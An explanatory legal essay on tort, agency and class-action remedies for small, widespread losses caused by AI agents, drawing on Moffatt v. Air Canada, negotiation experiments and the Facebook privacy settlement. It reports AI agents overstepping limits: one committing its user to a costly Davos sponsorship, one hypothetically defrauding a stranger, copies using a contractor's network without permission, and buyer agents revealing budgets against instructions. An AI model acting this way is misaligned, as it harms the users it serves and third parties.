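# Legal remedies for economic loss, manipulation and other diffuse harms from AI agents

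## Why small losses spread over many people rarely reach a court

Tort law is the part of civil law that makes people and firms pay for the harm their wrongs cause. It protects people best against physical injury, where the victim knows of the harm, a doctor's bill measures it and there is usually someone to blame. AI agents (AI systems that take actions for a person or a firm, such as buying, pricing, answering customers or posting messages) can cause harm without physically injuring anyone. A shopping agent can pick the more expensive of two kettles, pricing software can add a few dollars to many thousands of rents, and a chatbot can persuade its users of something false. Most people never notice such harm, but the total loss can still run to many millions of dollars.

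Several terms for such harms overlap. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. Epistemic harm is damage to people's beliefs or their ability to judge what is true. A diffuse harm is small for each person but large in total because many people bear it. The law governing most of these claims is much older than AI. Judges developed it in disputes over a ship's propeller, a rubber importer's accounts and, more recently, a gas leak.

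### The four elements of a negligence claim

To succeed in negligence, the ordinary tort claim for carelessness, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate.

Many claims for lost money fail because courts find no duty of care. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), Justice Cuéllar explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the state's judges presume such a duty where the harm is to body or property, but not where the claimant has lost only money. Claims about states of mind fare little better. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan finds a duty to avoid causing emotional distress only in narrow circumstances, such as when a person witnesses the negligent killing of someone close or a mortician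 mishandles a relative's body. He cites a 2011 New Jersey appeals court decision that rejected distress claims from vegetarians who had been served meat at a restaurant. Courts are therefore unlikely to accept a claim from someone nudged towards a different political opinion.

In negligence law, breach means falling short of the care a reasonable person would take, and nobody has settled what that standard requires of software. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers for this reason. For example, it is unclear whether a shopping agent must find the cheapest kettle, the best one, or merely a decent one. One expensive kettle doesn't prove carelessness, and each buyer sees only their own purchase. A pattern of poor choices would show up only in the firm's own records of millions of purchases.

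Causation depends on what would have happened without the agent. A buyer whom an agent steered to a more expensive kettle might have chosen it anyway. Causation is even harder to prove for beliefs, because people form their opinions from many sources at once. If a persuasive agent changed the views of 2% of its million users, a statistician could show that it had changed about 20,000 minds, but no individual user could show that theirs was one of them.

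A $6 loss is real damage, so a claim for it can succeed in principle, but in practice the cost of suing defeats it. A changed belief has no price, and courts have nothing to compensate until it leads to a harm they recognise, such as money spent or an illness left untreated. US federal courts also require standing, under which the person suing must have suffered a concrete injury.

### The economic loss rule

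The obstacle at the duty stage is the economic loss rule, under which negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss. Whether a person can recover lost money depends on how it was lost. A worker whose leg breaks in a factory explosion can recover lost wages from whoever carelessly caused the explosion. A colleague who escaped unhurt but lost wages because the factory was destroyed generally cannot recover them, and courts in California and Connecticut have refused such claims.

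Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927) is the classic American statement on losses that reach the claimant through damage to someone else's property. The claimants had hired a steamship, the *Bjornefjord*. While it was in dry dock, the dock company carelessly damaged the propeller, and the hirers lost the use of the ship for two weeks in August 1917. The dock company settled with the ship's owners. The hirers sued for their own loss and won in two courts, but the US Supreme Court reversed. Holmes reasoned that the damage wronged only the propeller's owners. The hirers lost money solely because of their contract with the owners, which the dock company had not known about, and Holmes wrote that "the law does not spread its protection so far."

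Four years later, New York's highest court heard a case about a loss caused by relying on an inaccurate audit. The auditors Touche, Niven & Co. had certified a balance sheet that valued a rubber importer at more than $1 million. The importer was insolvent, and its staff had invented $706,843 of sales to hide this. The auditors had supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not which ones. A finance company named Ultramares lent money on the strength of one copy, the importer went bankrupt, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.32. In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) accepted that the evidence supported a finding of careless work but rejected the negligence claim. He feared that a mere slip could make auditors liable to "an indeterminate class" of people, for sums and over periods that nobody could predict. The court ordered a new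 trial on the fraud claim.

The gas leak case tested the rule on a much larger scale. From October 2015, a storage facility outside Los Angeles leaked natural gas for four months. About 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses, including a martial arts school, a day care and restaurants, lost customers. The businesses sued on behalf of everyone trading within five miles. They lost because none of the named claimants alleged injury or property damage.

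Cuéllar's main reason was that liability would have no clear boundary. He saw no ground for compensating a shop 4.9 miles from the leak but not one at 5.1 miles, or for excluding the shop's suppliers and laid-off staff, and he saw no date on which the losses ended. He also reasoned that open-ended liability would push firms to give up useful activities altogether. A shop can estimate and insure its own possible losses, he added, but no insurer can price a gas company's exposure to a whole district's lost trade. Where the loss comes from a deal gone wrong, he followed earlier cases in treating contract, warranty and fraud as the better tools, since the parties could have agreed who would bear the risk.

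Some of this fits AI agents badly. A firm that runs a shopping agent has a list of its users and what each paid, so the class and the amount are about as determinate as they could be. In a footnote, Cuéllar left open whether the line-drawing problems persist in cyberspace, and pointed to a Pennsylvania case about money lost through a data breach. People also don't insure against small overcharges, such as paying $6 too much for a kettle.

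Users agree to a firm's terms but do not write them, which weakens the argument that they should have to rely on their contract. The California court has since confirmed, in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), that the economic loss rule also bars negligence claims in deference to a contract between the two sides. But as Ball observes, software companies offer their products as is and disclaim all liability in agreements that consumers have almost no power to negotiate. He would still like contracts to play a larger role for AI agents, with AI systems negotiating how to share the risk in each deal. A reader replied under his essay that this leaves out people who never signed anything, such as a bystander harmed by somebody else's agent. That seems right for strangers to the deal. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties, but this depends on the contracting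 parties being willing to pay for it or a legislature requiring them to.

The main exception to the rule in California is a "special relationship", where the defendant carelessly carried out a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. A notary who carelessly prepared a will had to pay the woman who would have inherited under it, and a builder who finished late had to pay the restaurant that was renting the premises, though neither claimant had hired the defendant. Commercial fishermen can recover for fish that an oil spill kills. Many courts also allow claims for negligent misrepresentation, which is careless false information given to someone who was meant to rely on it. The rule does not apply to deliberate deceit.

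The scope of the exceptions depends on where the claimant sues. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court let an airline claim for business it lost when a railway fire closed its terminal for twelve hours, because the airline belonged to an identifiable group whose losses the railway had particular reason to foresee. Almost no other state has followed. The rules vary more widely outside the United States. English courts reject most claims for purely financial loss, except against people who took on responsibility for another's affairs. Germany's civil code lists the interests it protects against carelessness, which include life, health and property but not wealth as such. France's code has one general clause on fault that does not distinguish financial from other losses, so French judges limit these claims mainly through the requirements of causation and certain damage.

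For AI agents, the rule produces what Ramakrishnan calls a remedial black hole. In his example, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds an innocent stranger to do so. Even if the developer tested the model carelessly, it owes the stranger nothing under the standard doctrine, just as a stock trader whose escaped parrot gives out market tips owes nothing to the people who follow them. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He rejects a general duty to prevent economic loss, which he considers far too broad, and a general duty not to enable fraud, because it would expose a coding teacher to lawsuits over a pupil's crimes.

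A court could adopt that approach with little change to existing law. It would cover an agent that lies to get money, but probably not one that only lists a more expensive kettle first.

### The arithmetic of small claims

Suppose the economic loss rule vanished, and every user of a shopping agent had a good claim. Hardly any would bring it. A person who is suing for the money will sue only if

p × L > c

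where p is the chance of winning, L is the loss and c is the cost of suing, including fees and time off work. In countries where the loser pays the winner's lawyers, c is higher still, because it includes the risk of paying for both sides.

A shopping agent with 10 million users might steer them to more expensive goods, so that over a year each pays $6 more than they would have with honest advice. The total harm is $60 million. If bringing a claim costs $75, even a user who is certain to win would spend $75 to recover $6. With a 50% chance of winning, the claim is worth $3, so suing loses $72 on average, and the overcharge would have to exceed $150 before a suit made sense. If all 10 million users sued, they would spend $750 million to recover at most $60 million.

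So users do not sue, and the firm knows it. If 100 of them sued anyway and all won, the firm would pay $600 for a harm of $60 million, or one cent for every thousand dollars of harm. Its own legal bills might well be larger than the awards, but at $5,000 a case they would come to $500,000, still under 1 percent of the harm.

Each user's decision not to sue is sensible, but it doesn't account for how lawsuits affect the firm. A credible threat of 10 million suits would have led the firm to make the agent honest. Because no single user would get the full benefit of that threat, none will pay to sue.

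### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between letting victims sue after a harm and setting rules beforehand: whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. In the $6 example, the first consideration favours liability, because the firm knows far more than any official about how its agent ranks products. The second matters little if the firm is large enough to pay $60 million, though a three-person start-up that had built the agent could not. The last two favour regulation, because the firm would almost certainly escape suit and 10 million separate cases would cost more than ten times what they recovered.

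His companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into mathematics. A firm spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability r(x) of causing a harm of size h. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + r(x) × h

that is, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if victims sue only with probability q, and the firm's assets are y, the firm on its own account minimises

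x + r(x) × q × min(h, y)

because it pays only when someone sues, and never more than it has. It therefore takes the care that would be right for a harm of only q × min(h, y). Shavell's reasons why an injurer might escape suit include harm that is hard to trace to its source and harm that is "highly dispersed".

In the shopping example h is $60 million and q is 100 in 10 million, so the firm behaves as though the harm were $600. Suppose a $1 million testing programme would cut the chance of the steering from 50 percent to 10 percent. It would save users 0.4 × $60 million = $24 million on average, far more than it costs. But it would save the firm only 0.4 × $600 = $240 in damages, so the firm will not pay for it.

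Much of the $60 million that users lose is a gain to the sellers, so an economist who counts only society's total wealth would set h lower, at the value lost when people buy things that suit them less well. The larger figure is the right one if the aim is to protect buyers' money.

In the model, the authority cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard suited to the average risk. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Regulation still does better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when firms are much alike. Using both is usually best, since the standard can be a little looser where the fear of being sued pushes the most dangerous firms to take more care than it requires. When q is very low, as in the $6 example, liability adds nothing and regulation might as well be used alone.

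The model favors regulation, however, because it assumes that every firm must meet the standard before it may operate. Real authorities find only some violations, so they face a version of the same problem. The usual answer is a penalty larger than the harm. If an authority catches one such scheme in five, it needs a $300 million penalty to make a $60 million harm unprofitable. Ramakrishnan accepts Shavell's point that the developer knows most about its AI model, but argues that the prospect of liability gives it a reason not to look for risks or disclose those it finds. He concludes that government bodies or independent experts have to check developers' work in advance.

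### What can replace the individual suit

The other legal routes do not require any one victim's loss to satisfy p × L > c. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, if a judge certifies the group as a class. L then becomes $60 million instead of $6, and even a 30 percent chance of winning is worth $18 million. A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can investigate at public expense and seek refunds or a change in conduct without waiting for a victim to sue. A state attorney general can sue under consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and seek civil penalties. These are paid to the state for each violation, regardless of how much any individual lost.

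A government can sue over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, to have the interference stopped and repaired. The idea that one public suit should replace many private ones is old. Cuéllar quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it unreasonable "to multiply suits by giving every man a separate right of action". The gas company reported that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to pay $120 million in a settlement with local authorities, though the businesses that had lost only income could not recover that loss in negligence.

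Finally, a legislature can pass a statute creating a claim that the courts have refused to recognize. California has done so more than once. After its Supreme Court ruled against owners who had sued over building defects, the legislature gave homeowners a detailed procedure for claims against negligent builders. Under the state's oil spill law, people who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources can recover lost profits without proving fault.

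## The Air Canada chatbot and agents that shop for their users

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because under the bereavement policy on a page the answer linked to, passengers could not apply after the trip. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket for C$794.98, bought the flight home five days later for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction the next day.

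The two sides exchanged emails until February 2023, when an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, then claimed C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims cheaply and informally. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) from the written evidence, without a hearing.

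Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, like any static page. California's legislature has since ruled out a similar argument. Under AB 316, a firm that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*).

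### Why Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. The claimant must prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer created the duty. On carelessness, he noted that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which was right, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

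The chatbot had answered one customer about that customer's own trip, so Air Canada did not face the indeterminate class of claimants that worried Cardozo in the auditors' case. The loss was also easy to measure. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way. Air Canada offered no other figure, and Rivers inferred that it had none that would help its case. He put the price Moffatt had paid at C$1,630.36 and the correct price of the two flights, with taxes and charges, at C$979.48, and awarded the difference, C$650.88. The two tickets actually add up to C$1,640.36, so the award seems to have been C$10 too small. With interest and the tribunal's fee, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

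Air Canada argued that its tariff, the document containing its terms, protected it. Rivers rejected this defence because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy. The terms might have changed the result, and a firm that submits its own could have a stronger defence.

The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. In an email to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases, which concerned automated tools programmed in advance.

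Few customers would have got as far as Moffatt did. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an employee had quoted a price, but it still took 15 months from buying the first ticket to getting the decision. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which many people would have taken. The tribunal's low cost made the claim worth bringing. It charged C$125 in fees, generally orders the loser to reimburse them and didn't require a lawyer. In an ordinary court, the legal fees could easily have exceeded the C$650.88 awarded. The order benefited only Moffatt, so anyone else who had read the same answer and paid full fare would have had to bring their own claim.

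### Experiments with agents that bargain

Moffatt could point to a false statement, but people whose AI agent simply buys badly have no such evidence and often won't know they have lost anything.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how large such losses might be. They had AI models bargain with each other over real electronics, vehicles and property. They gave both agents the retail price. The buyer agent also had a budget and was told to get the lowest price it could, while the seller agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost and was told to maximise its profit. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The budgets ran from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so in some cases the right choice was to walk away. The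 researchers stopped any negotiation that reached 30 rounds.

To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, they compared 39 cases in which every pairing they studied had reached a deal. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1% off the retail price. When the older GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0% and the average payment rose by 2.1%. Another weak model, Qwen-14B, paid 1.1% more than DeepSeek-R1. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so property must dominate these payment figures. At the average discounts, a $1,000 laptop would cost about $939 with the stronger agent and $970 with the weaker one. The user of the weaker agent would pay $31 more, but would see only that the laptop cost $30 less than the retail price.

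The merchant's choice of agent affected the discount more than the user's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discounts that the best and worst buyer agents got differed by only 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller agent moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. A court asking why a user overpaid would therefore have to look at both agents.

The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the stronger models did so in 3% or less. Some buyer agents paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these negotiations and found that the seller had often asked for the buyer's budget early on. The buyer agent disclosed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then based its price on that number. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less, and those with the highest budgets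 got average discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than those with the lowest. A user may therefore pay more simply because the agent has access to their full bank account.

These were simulations with little tuning of the instructions, and the researchers used another AI model to estimate the wholesale costs. All nine models are now well behind the best available, so crude errors such as going over budget have probably become rarer. The gap between users may last longer, because in a separate test with six sizes of one model family, larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. People with cheap agents could therefore stay at a disadvantage against merchants that can afford better ones.

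### The user's two contracts

The laptop buyer has a contract with the shop and another with the firm that supplies the agent. The contract with the shop is almost certainly binding. In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a case about an automatic car park, English judges accepted that a customer can make a contract with a business through its machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did.

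A poor price is not a reason to undo the purchase. An article in the Solicitors Journal describes a Singapore case, *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which a system failure led trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market rate. Most of the judges decided whether a mistake had undone the trades by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the program, and they let the trades stand. A buyer who got a 3% discount instead of a 6% one has a much weaker case for undoing the purchase.

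The contract with the agent's supplier could help the user if it promised the lowest price, but software contracts usually disclaim liability. A supplier that produced its terms in court would have the contractual defence that Air Canada failed to prove.

### What a human agent would owe

A person hired to buy a laptop would owe the client much more than software firms usually promise. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, requires agents to act loyally, stay within their authority and make reasonable efforts to tell clients what they would want to know. Agents may not profit from the deal without the client's consent. If the buyer took a secret commission from the shop, a court could order the buyer to hand it over, even if the client had lost nothing.

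*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers how far these duties can apply to AI. Under the *Restatement*, only people, organisations, governments and other bodies with legal capacity can be agents, so software cannot owe the duties itself, and it is less clear whether the firm that runs it owes them instead. Kolt still thinks the duties are a good guide to what AI agents should do. He observes that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents and that nothing makes those agents loyal to their users by default. Among other ideas, he discusses a presumption of disloyalty, which an agent would have to rebut by explaining how its actions served the user.

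Such a rule might cover an agent that recommended one laptop because the shop was paying a commission, but not an agent that bargained badly. Kolt himself argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence, whereas the usual worry about human agents is their motives. His example is a customer service agent that gets a company's policies wrong in an unfamiliar situation, which is close to what happened to Moffatt.

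Agency law is more useful when an agent exceeds its instructions. Yao recounts a case that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access to the event but not to commit him to a major payment. He adds that broad instructions can support either side in such a dispute.

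A user whose agent exceeds a fixed budget is in a better position than Heyneman was, because the limit is a number. But most of the loss in the laptop example would occur within the agent's authority. If the user sets a limit of $1,200 and the agent buys the laptop for $970, the only instruction it may have broken is to find the lowest price, and the user would have difficulty showing that a lower price was available.

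### Whether existing negligence law can cope

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts can deal with AI agents by adjusting existing law on negligence and defective products. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how different AI is from earlier technology, and he judges each liability rule by the incentives it creates. Users can decide whether to rely on an agent and how carefully to use it, so it makes sense to leave some losses with them. If they knew an agent's weaknesses, they would also choose better agents, which would give developers a reason to improve. Herbosch accepts that this stops working when a system is too complex for its users to understand. In that case he favours strict liability for the developer (liability without proof of carelessness), reduced if the user was careless.

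In the laptop example, this reasoning points towards the developer. The user could protect themselves only by checking other prices or doing the bargaining themselves, and Herbosch acknowledges that checking everything an AI agent produces would remove much of its value. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), a shorter essay, also suggests a way around the problem of proving causation. When a doctor's carelessness deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award the value of the harm multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. Suppose an agent built with reasonable care would have had a 50% chance of getting the laptop for $939. The user would then receive half of the $31, or $15.50. The method makes causation easier to prove, but it reduces a claim that was already too small to be worth bringing.

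A bigger problem, and a decisive one, is that the user of a shopping agent loses only money. Herbosch says little about the kind of loss, because he thinks AI leaves the law on damage largely unchanged, but he notes that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss and that product liability law consistently does. California's "special relationship" exception probably doesn't help, even though the whole purpose of the purchase is to benefit the user, because the user has a contract with the supplier and the state's courts generally leave disputes over such losses to the contract.

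Kolt is much less confident that familiar tools will work. Profit sharing can motivate a human agent but not software. Monitoring agents that act at superhuman speed takes a lot of work, and there is little point in delegating if people have to check everything. A second AI system could check the first but might share its weaknesses. Kolt seems right about monitoring, since a user who cannot tell a good price from a bad one will never complain. His point about money matters less for liability, because a court would order the company to pay and companies respond to costs. Herbosch's account is therefore the better guide to who should pay, though it does not help a user who never learns of the loss.

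Official papers in two countries come closer to Herbosch's conclusions. According to the Solicitors Journal, a Singapore government body published a discussion paper on AI agents in May 2026, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and academics, issued a non-binding statement on AI harms in July. Both bodies concluded that contract and negligence law may cover many cases but need some adaptation. They also recognised that carelessness or causation may be hard to prove when nobody can easily reconstruct how a system reached its output. The journal found no court decision directly about AI agents that plan and act for themselves, so these views remain untested.

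### How mock jurors move the blame

If an American case about a shopping agent reached a jury, the jurors might have to divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied how people do this. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four stories about accidental harm involving AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

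In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. One of them gave it 65% of the fault for deleting business data and assigned none to the company, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved. Air Canada similarly argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

In the second round, participants could no longer assign blame to the AI system. Three of them had given the same first answer about the leaked manuscript, with 10% of the blame for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. One later moved the whole 15% to the company. Another changed to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, which left the company with less blame than before. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%), some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. Some of this is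 expected, because everyone's share rises when one party drops out. By a stricter measure that counts only increases beyond a proportional one, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 27% of answers.

None of the four stories involves shopping, but the pattern would be worse for a shopper, who is both the user and the victim. Adding the 25% and 45% shares would put 70% of the fault on the shopper, who would then recover nothing in the many US states that bar claimants who are at least half to blame. Jurors might also reason that the shopper should have checked the price, though Rivers refused to expect this of Moffatt.

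Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless companies and careless users jointly liable for harm from generative AI, so that a victim can collect the full amount owed from whichever can pay. That would help a person if a stranger's agent deleted their data. It would do little for the laptop buyer, because there is no separate user whose share the company could be made to cover. The researchers concede that joint liability does not help when the blame shifts only to the victim.

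### Identifiable owners and logs

Moffatt could tell whom to claim against because the chatbot was on Air Canada's website. This may be harder when many agents deal with one another. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine an agent that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, consults other companies' AI services and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI calls, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to having run the one that approved connecting to the contractor's network.

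Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should tie every action by an AI agent to an identifiable human, much as banks must know who their customers are. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, so that anyone who dealt with it could trace its owners. The owners could be liable for harms they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough and that the law would have to require it.

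This would help a shopper cheated by an anonymous seller's agent. But the laptop buyer already knows who the shop and the supplier are. An A-corp could also have too little money for liability to make it careful, like some firms in Shavell's model.

Yao proposes relying on an agent's log, which would record what the user asked for, what the agent did at each step and where it departed from its instructions. He wants courts to treat the log as the main evidence and to hold developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would include keeping such logs and checking that the agent stays within the user's limits. In the Davos case, a log could show whether the agent had ever asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship.

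When an agent strikes a poor bargain, the user could use its log to prove carelessness more easily than loss. The log might show that the agent revealed the user's budget and then accepted the first price below it, which is how Zhu and colleagues traced the overpayments in their experiment. But one user's log cannot show what a better agent would have paid. Proving that requires the supplier's records of many purchases, which a regulator with the power to demand them, or the lawyers in a class action, could compare.

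## The Cambridge Analytica class action over Facebook users' data

In 2013 and 2014 a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and about their friends, most of whom had never seen the quiz. Facebook let outside apps do this at the time. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, and through them it reached roughly 87 million profiles. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, which used it to target advertisements. The firm's clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign (ABC News, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections*, 2026).

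The Facebook users in the class lost control over who knew what they liked and who their friends were, but hardly any of them lost money. Their lawyers therefore had to put a monetary value on a harm that has no obvious one.

### From the lawsuit to the payments

The news broke in March 2018 and users soon sued. The federal courts combined their cases before Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco. The complaint went beyond the quiz and alleged that Facebook had given thousands of apps and business partners access to users' data without proper consent. The claims included invasion of privacy, breach of contract, negligence and violation of the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 statute that bars video providers from disclosing what a customer has watched.

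Facebook argued that people give up their privacy in anything they share with friends. In a 2019 ruling, Judge Chhabria disagreed and let most of the claims proceed. He was less receptive to the argument that users had lost money. Their data was worth something to Facebook, but he saw no reason to think an individual user could have sold it. The users could sue because he accepted the disclosure itself as an injury.

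In December 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay $725 million without admitting wrongdoing. Chhabria approved the deal in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023). It covered everyone who had used Facebook in the United States between May 2007 and December 2022. Two class members who thought the sum too small appealed and lost in *Akins v. Facebook, Inc* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The objections delayed payment for more than 15 months, according to *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upholds Facebook Settlement*, a statement by Keller Rohrback, one of the law firms that brought the case. The first users were paid in late summer 2025, about seven and a half years after the scandal broke and more than a decade after the quiz.

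The lawyers received 25% of the fund, about $181 million. Chhabria checked this against what they would have charged by the hour and found it was 1.99 times as much, which implies about $91 million of work that no single user would have paid for.

More than 240 million people could have claimed a share, and AARP's *Second Batch of Facebook User Privacy Settlement Payments Have Begun* reports that about 28 million did. The administrator rejected many claims as duplicates or suspected frauds. Levine (2025), in *Facebook $725 Million Privacy Settlement Payments Begin*, reports that it approved more than 17 million, which is about 7% of the people eligible. Each claimant's share depended on how many months they had held an active account. The average payment was $29.42 and the largest was $38.36, according to a court filing reported by Money (2025). In June 2026, people who had cashed their payment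 began to receive another $4.67 to $7.32 from uncashed payments, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

These sums depended on most people not claiming. After the lawyers' fee, the fund held about $544 million, or $2.27 for each of the 240 million class members.

### How $29 compares with the harm

Meta could not say how many outside firms had seen a particular user's data, or how often. Chhabria accepted months on the platform as a stand-in for exposure, because Meta confirmed that people with older accounts had generally been more exposed. Someone whose profile went to Cambridge Analytica was therefore paid no more than someone with an equally old account whose profile did not.

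Few courts have tried to put a figure on this kind of harm. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in November 2024, in a case about strangers who had scraped Facebook users' names and phone numbers. It treated users' loss of control over their data as damage in itself and suggested that about €100 might be enough compensation. The average payment in the American settlement was a little over a quarter of that, for data that was often more revealing. Paying €100 to all 240 million American users would have cost Meta roughly $25 billion.

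### Common questions and individual ones

Before a class action can proceed in a US federal court, a judge must find that the class is too large for every member to join the suit individually, that its members share common questions, and that the named claimants have typical claims and will represent the rest adequately. If the class seeks money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving the dispute.

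Whether Facebook had told its users the truth about outside apps was a question common to the class. Consent to the sharing, one of Facebook's main defences, was much more individual because it depended on when each user had joined and which settings they had chosen. Chhabria wrote that past settings and app permissions were "nearly impossible to determine". The two objectors said that the consent defence was weaker against people who had joined before 2009, and that those users deserved more. Both courts rejected this.

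Chhabria certified the class for the settlement only, so nobody knows whether it would have survived a contested certification hearing. A judge approving a settlement does not have to ask whether a trial would be manageable, since there won't be one. The risk of losing a contested hearing weakens class lawyers' bargaining position, which probably helped lower the settlement amount.

Class members are bound by a settlement unless they opt out. Notices about the Facebook settlement reached more than 93% of a target audience of 253 million, and people had until 26 July 2023 to exclude themselves. Meta paid $725 million regardless of who received it, but the settlement compensated only one in ten of the people it covered. The rest, more than 200 million people, did nothing, so they received no money and gave up the right to sue over the same facts. Most of them lost little, because they would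 never have sued.

### Contracts that ban class actions

Facebook's terms sent disputes to California courts. Many other firms require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, and bar customers from combining their claims.

The US Supreme Court made arbitration clauses that ban class actions very hard to escape in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for phones that AT&T advertised as free, but it charged them $30.22 in sales tax. California's courts generally refused to enforce class bans in standard consumer contracts where the sums were small and the customer alleged a scheme to cheat many people. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides that rule. Justice Scalia reasoned that class procedures would make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for defendants. He also noted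 that AT&T's clause was generous, since it promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than the company's last offer. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that no rational lawyer would take a case for the fees on a $30.22 claim.

That claim was almost exactly equal to the average Facebook payment. Facebook could probably have kept the whole case out of court if its terms had included a clause like AT&T's. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers contained both an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, which new users could reject within 30 days. Claimants' lawyers have partly countered such clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, leaving the company to pay most of the fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed about 75,000 demands for users of its Echo speakers.

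### Class members without a concrete injury

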